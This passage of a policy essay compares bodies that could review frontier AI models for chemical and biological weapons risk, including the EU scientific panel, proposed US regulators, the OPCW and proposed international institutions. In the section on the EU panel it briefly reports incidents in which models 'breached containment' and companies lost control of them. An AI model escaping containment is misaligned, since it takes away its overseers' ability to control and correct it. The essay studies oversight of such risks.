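The institutes are parts of governments, so they can't be fully independent of them. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably look after their own interests too. These national interests matter little in advice on how to keep test logs, but they could matter a great deal if the institutes had to decide whether an American company's model was too dangerous to release.

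### Bodies with legal power

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, set up a scientific panel with more formal power than any other group of AI scientists considered here. According to Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country has at least one member.

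If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, a simple majority can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and ask for changes. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties to assess and reduce the danger and report serious incidents. Panel members may carry out evaluations themselves. A third of the members can propose that the Commission request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

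Developers therefore have to deal with the Commission. The Act allows the Commission to use its powers in response to the panel's alert but doesn't require it to, so the scientists still depend on officials who may have other priorities.

The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert yet, but it has already influenced what the Commission asks developers. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. By 23 November its members had contributed questions to the Commission's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

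The panel's independence rules also bar members from working for or having a contract with a company that provides such models, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

Chemistry is the panel's weak point. The panel only began planning its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at the November meeting. The European Commission highlights members' skills in areas such as evaluating models and understanding cyberattacks, but not chemistry. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, but these don't give them clearance to see weapons secrets. The panel can also issue alerts only about general-purpose models, so it probably couldn't issue one about a specialist program that designs toxic molecules.

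The United States could create a stronger regulator. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would set up a new one in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how far they would go:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.
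- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, relied on independent audits, incident reports and regular risk assessments.

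None of the bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to start again. Such a regulator would have excellent access to models and could use staff with existing federal clearances. But it would belong to one government, whose leaders could overrule its scientists or press them to favour American companies.

The White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. That could give many more people access to unreleased models, but nobody has yet shown that the auditors would reach the right answer, which is the problem proficiency tests address.

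### How the candidates compare

These ratings are judgements, and the row for the American regulator assumes that Congress passes something close to the current proposals.

| Candidate | Access to unreleased models | People cleared for weapons work | Independence | Speed | Who has to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW and the Board | None | Yes, for chemistry | Good from AI companies, mixed from governments | Nine weeks for an urgent question, 22 months for the AI study | The Director-General, but no AI company |
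| Network of AI institutes | Through some members | In some members | Weak from governments | Months for a joint exercise | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | None | Not part of its work | Fairly good | About a year per edition, with updates | Nobody |
| UN panel | None | Not part of its work | Good | Four months for the preliminary report, then yearly | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | Limited, through the AI Office | No sign of it yet | Good from AI companies, fairly good from the Commission | Weeks for questions to companies | Companies must answer the Commission, which can ignore an alert |
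| Proposed US regulator | Yes | Probably | Good from AI companies, none from its own government | Slow to start, then possibly fast | AI companies |

The EU panel and the proposed US regulator do best on power, and the OPCW does best on chemical knowledge. A combination of the two kinds would be stronger than either, but it would still face the problem of sharing secrets.

The bodies are less separate than they appear in the table. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. All three have good reason to want such a prominent scientist, and he helps each group know what the others are doing. But if the three agree about a danger, governments shouldn't count that as three fully independent opinions. A new review should recruit at least some people, especially chemists, who aren't on the other panels.

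### Objections to a treaty-style body

The most basic objection is that no treaty binds AI developers, so every company could ignore even an excellent report from a scientific committee.

But treaties usually reach companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to pass laws covering people and businesses on their territory, and those laws give inspectors access to factories. An AI review could likewise send its findings to regulators that already have power, starting with the EU's AI Office. This works only where a suitable law exists and a regulator is willing to use it. Even a treaty doesn't guarantee such a law, as gaps in the Convention members' legislation show.

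Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a standing scientific review. In September, American executives signed an accord that *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) called "morally binding". In November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The sentence in which the companies promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators includes both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

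American campaigners had already made a similar complaint about voluntary commitments. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations argued that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). They are right that a company can withdraw a voluntary offer when an audit matters most.

Speed is a harder problem. If a developer releases a new model every two months and a review takes a year, five or six newer models will be out before the reviewers finish. A committee of busy professors could not evaluate every model.

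The committee wouldn't have to review every new model itself. It could review the tests, the expert ratings and the rules for interpreting them, while institutes apply these to each model. A good chemistry test might remain useful for several models, and the committee would need to meet urgently only when a result was surprising. The EU panel helped write questions to companies within about six weeks, and the Board has also worked quickly on urgent questions. But six weeks is too slow if a company plans to release a dangerous model sooner than that, so someone would need the power to delay the release while the scientists work. The committee would also have to notice when a new kind of model made its tests useless.

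Private ownership is a smaller difference between AI and chemical weapons than it seems, since chemical plants are often private too. Companies accept OPCW inspections because their governments have agreed to them and inspectors must protect commercial secrets.

Unlike a chemical plant, an AI model can be copied and stolen whole. Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the company's premises and computers, as government evaluators might under the SAFE AI Act. They would also need a way to confirm that the company later released the version they tested, since a small amount of extra training can change what a model does.

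Rival governments may refuse to share what they find. China isn't in the institutes' network, and rival governments have little reason to tell each other which of their models would be most useful to a weapons programme. This is a serious problem for a body that collects everyone's results, but a much smaller one for a body that develops common methods. Laboratories from rival states already take the same OPCW proficiency tests, which don't reveal what their governments know. A review could also test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without help from the country where they were developed.

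US participation matters more than universal membership. Several leading developers are American, so without the US government's help, reviewers would have limited access to many of the models they most need to examine.

The last objection is that a central collection of dangerous test results would attract hackers. They already target the OPCW, and a file explaining which models help most with chemical weapons would give them an even stronger reason to break in.

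The best defence is not to create such a file. Each institute could keep its own detailed results, let a few cleared reviewers read them on site, and share only the conclusions. In a post that AISI summarised, Canada's AI Safety Institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. This advice is also good for security, because evaluators who collect only the results they need have less that can be stolen.

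If the group keeps results apart and no reviewer sees all of them, it could miss a danger that appears only when someone combines two models. At least one or two people would probably need wider access, with stricter checks on them than on the rest.

### A modest link between chemists and AI institutes

The OPCW and the government institutes could work together on chemical risks without a new treaty or organisation. The arrangement might work like this:

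1. The institutes write harmless chemistry tasks, and chemists chosen by the OPCW check whether the tasks need the same skills as weapons work.
2. The institutes give the tasks to models before release, under their existing agreements with developers.
3. Chemists with the right clearance read the detailed results at the institute that produced them.
4. Twice a year, the group publishes what it has learned about models' help with chemistry, separately from biology.
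5. The institutes and the Director-General reply in writing to each recommendation within 60 days.

This would address the biggest gap in the evidence at little cost. It could begin with the disagreement among Anthropic's chemistry experts.

The arrangement would give regulators better evidence for stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model, though it wouldn't itself stop the release. It would also make it harder for a company to rely on biological tests when it assesses chemical risk.

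Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this link. The OPCW working group's recommendations on outreach came closest, but they don't mention the AI institutes. The Paris signatories support the other half of the idea. They promised to develop common tests for frontier models, with particular attention to dangers including chemical and biological misuse, and recognised the network's role in making results more comparable. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. However, neither the United States nor Google signed.

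The review would need funding first, since the OPCW can hardly take on unfunded work. The European Union is the obvious donor because it belongs to the network and has already supported the OPCW's work on AI.

The institutes would also need developers' permission to show unreleased results to outside chemists. Security clearance could cause further delays, because a chemist cleared by one government can't automatically read another's secrets. The group might have to start with chemists from each institute's own country, which would make it less independent but much easier to arrange.

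Some OPCW members may object as well. Russia or China could reasonably ask why OPCW experts were helping a group of ten that excluded them. The OPCW could respond by sharing the harmless tasks and public findings with every member and inviting other countries' institutes to run the same tasks on their own models. A government that wants the restricted results would still be dissatisfied, but it would have no good reason to block the rest of the work.

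Biology would need a separate arrangement, at least until governments create the planned scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### A new international institution

A more ambitious arrangement would combine scientific advice with legal power. National laws would require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release. A committee of cleared scientists would set the tests, and institutes in several countries would run them. If a model crossed an agreed threshold for help with weapons, the developer would have to delay its release while governments publicly decided what to do. They would have to meet within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks.

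Norway and Finland have led the best-known call for a similar body. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. In September the group asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. They also wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The proposal covers much more than weapons, but an institution with those powers could easily review them too.

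The word "explore" leaves almost everything undecided, including who would pay, who would inspect and whether a meeting of governments could stop a release. The United States, China, Britain and France were also missing from the September list, though Britain and France signed the more cautious Paris declaration seven weeks later.

Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. In September, The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had discussed a new AI safety organisation with his counterparts. By 3 December, he was saying that governments needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers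 including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to support the idea.

The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. Governments set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate rules for banks and markets. Its standards aren't legally binding, and its members apply them through their own regulators. An AI board on the same lines could start much sooner than a treaty organisation, because dozens of parliaments wouldn't have to ratify a text first. But it would work only as well as its members' own laws, and most AI companies don't have the kind of powerful national regulators that banks had long before the Financial Stability Board existed.

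Another route would be to extend the Chemical Weapons Convention to cover AI tools for designing and making chemicals. Onzila Aziz argues for this in Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, on the grounds that AI could produce new toxic chemicals faster than governments can list them. The slow listing of the Salisbury nerve agents supports her point about speed.

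Her remedy would be extremely difficult to adopt if it meant amending the Convention's main text, since a single vote can block the change. The OPCW, whose inspectors are trained to examine chemical plants, would also have to regulate software that drug companies, universities and hobbyists use every day. The general purpose criterion already bans making a weapon with AI, so the Convention would be better used to help people recognise and test for that danger.

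American opposition is the first obstacle to almost any ambitious plan. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the United States rejected any push to regulate AI as other countries called for stronger oversight at the UN in September. President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

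The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November has encouraged European leaders, but it may help less with a treaty than they hope, because the president still conducts diplomacy and ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate. Congress has more control over domestic law, though a president can veto a bill. A law that required testing AI models before release and let the regulator share methods and conclusions with foreign institutes would do more for an international review than another declaration. It would give the scientists models to examine and an American official who could act on their findings.
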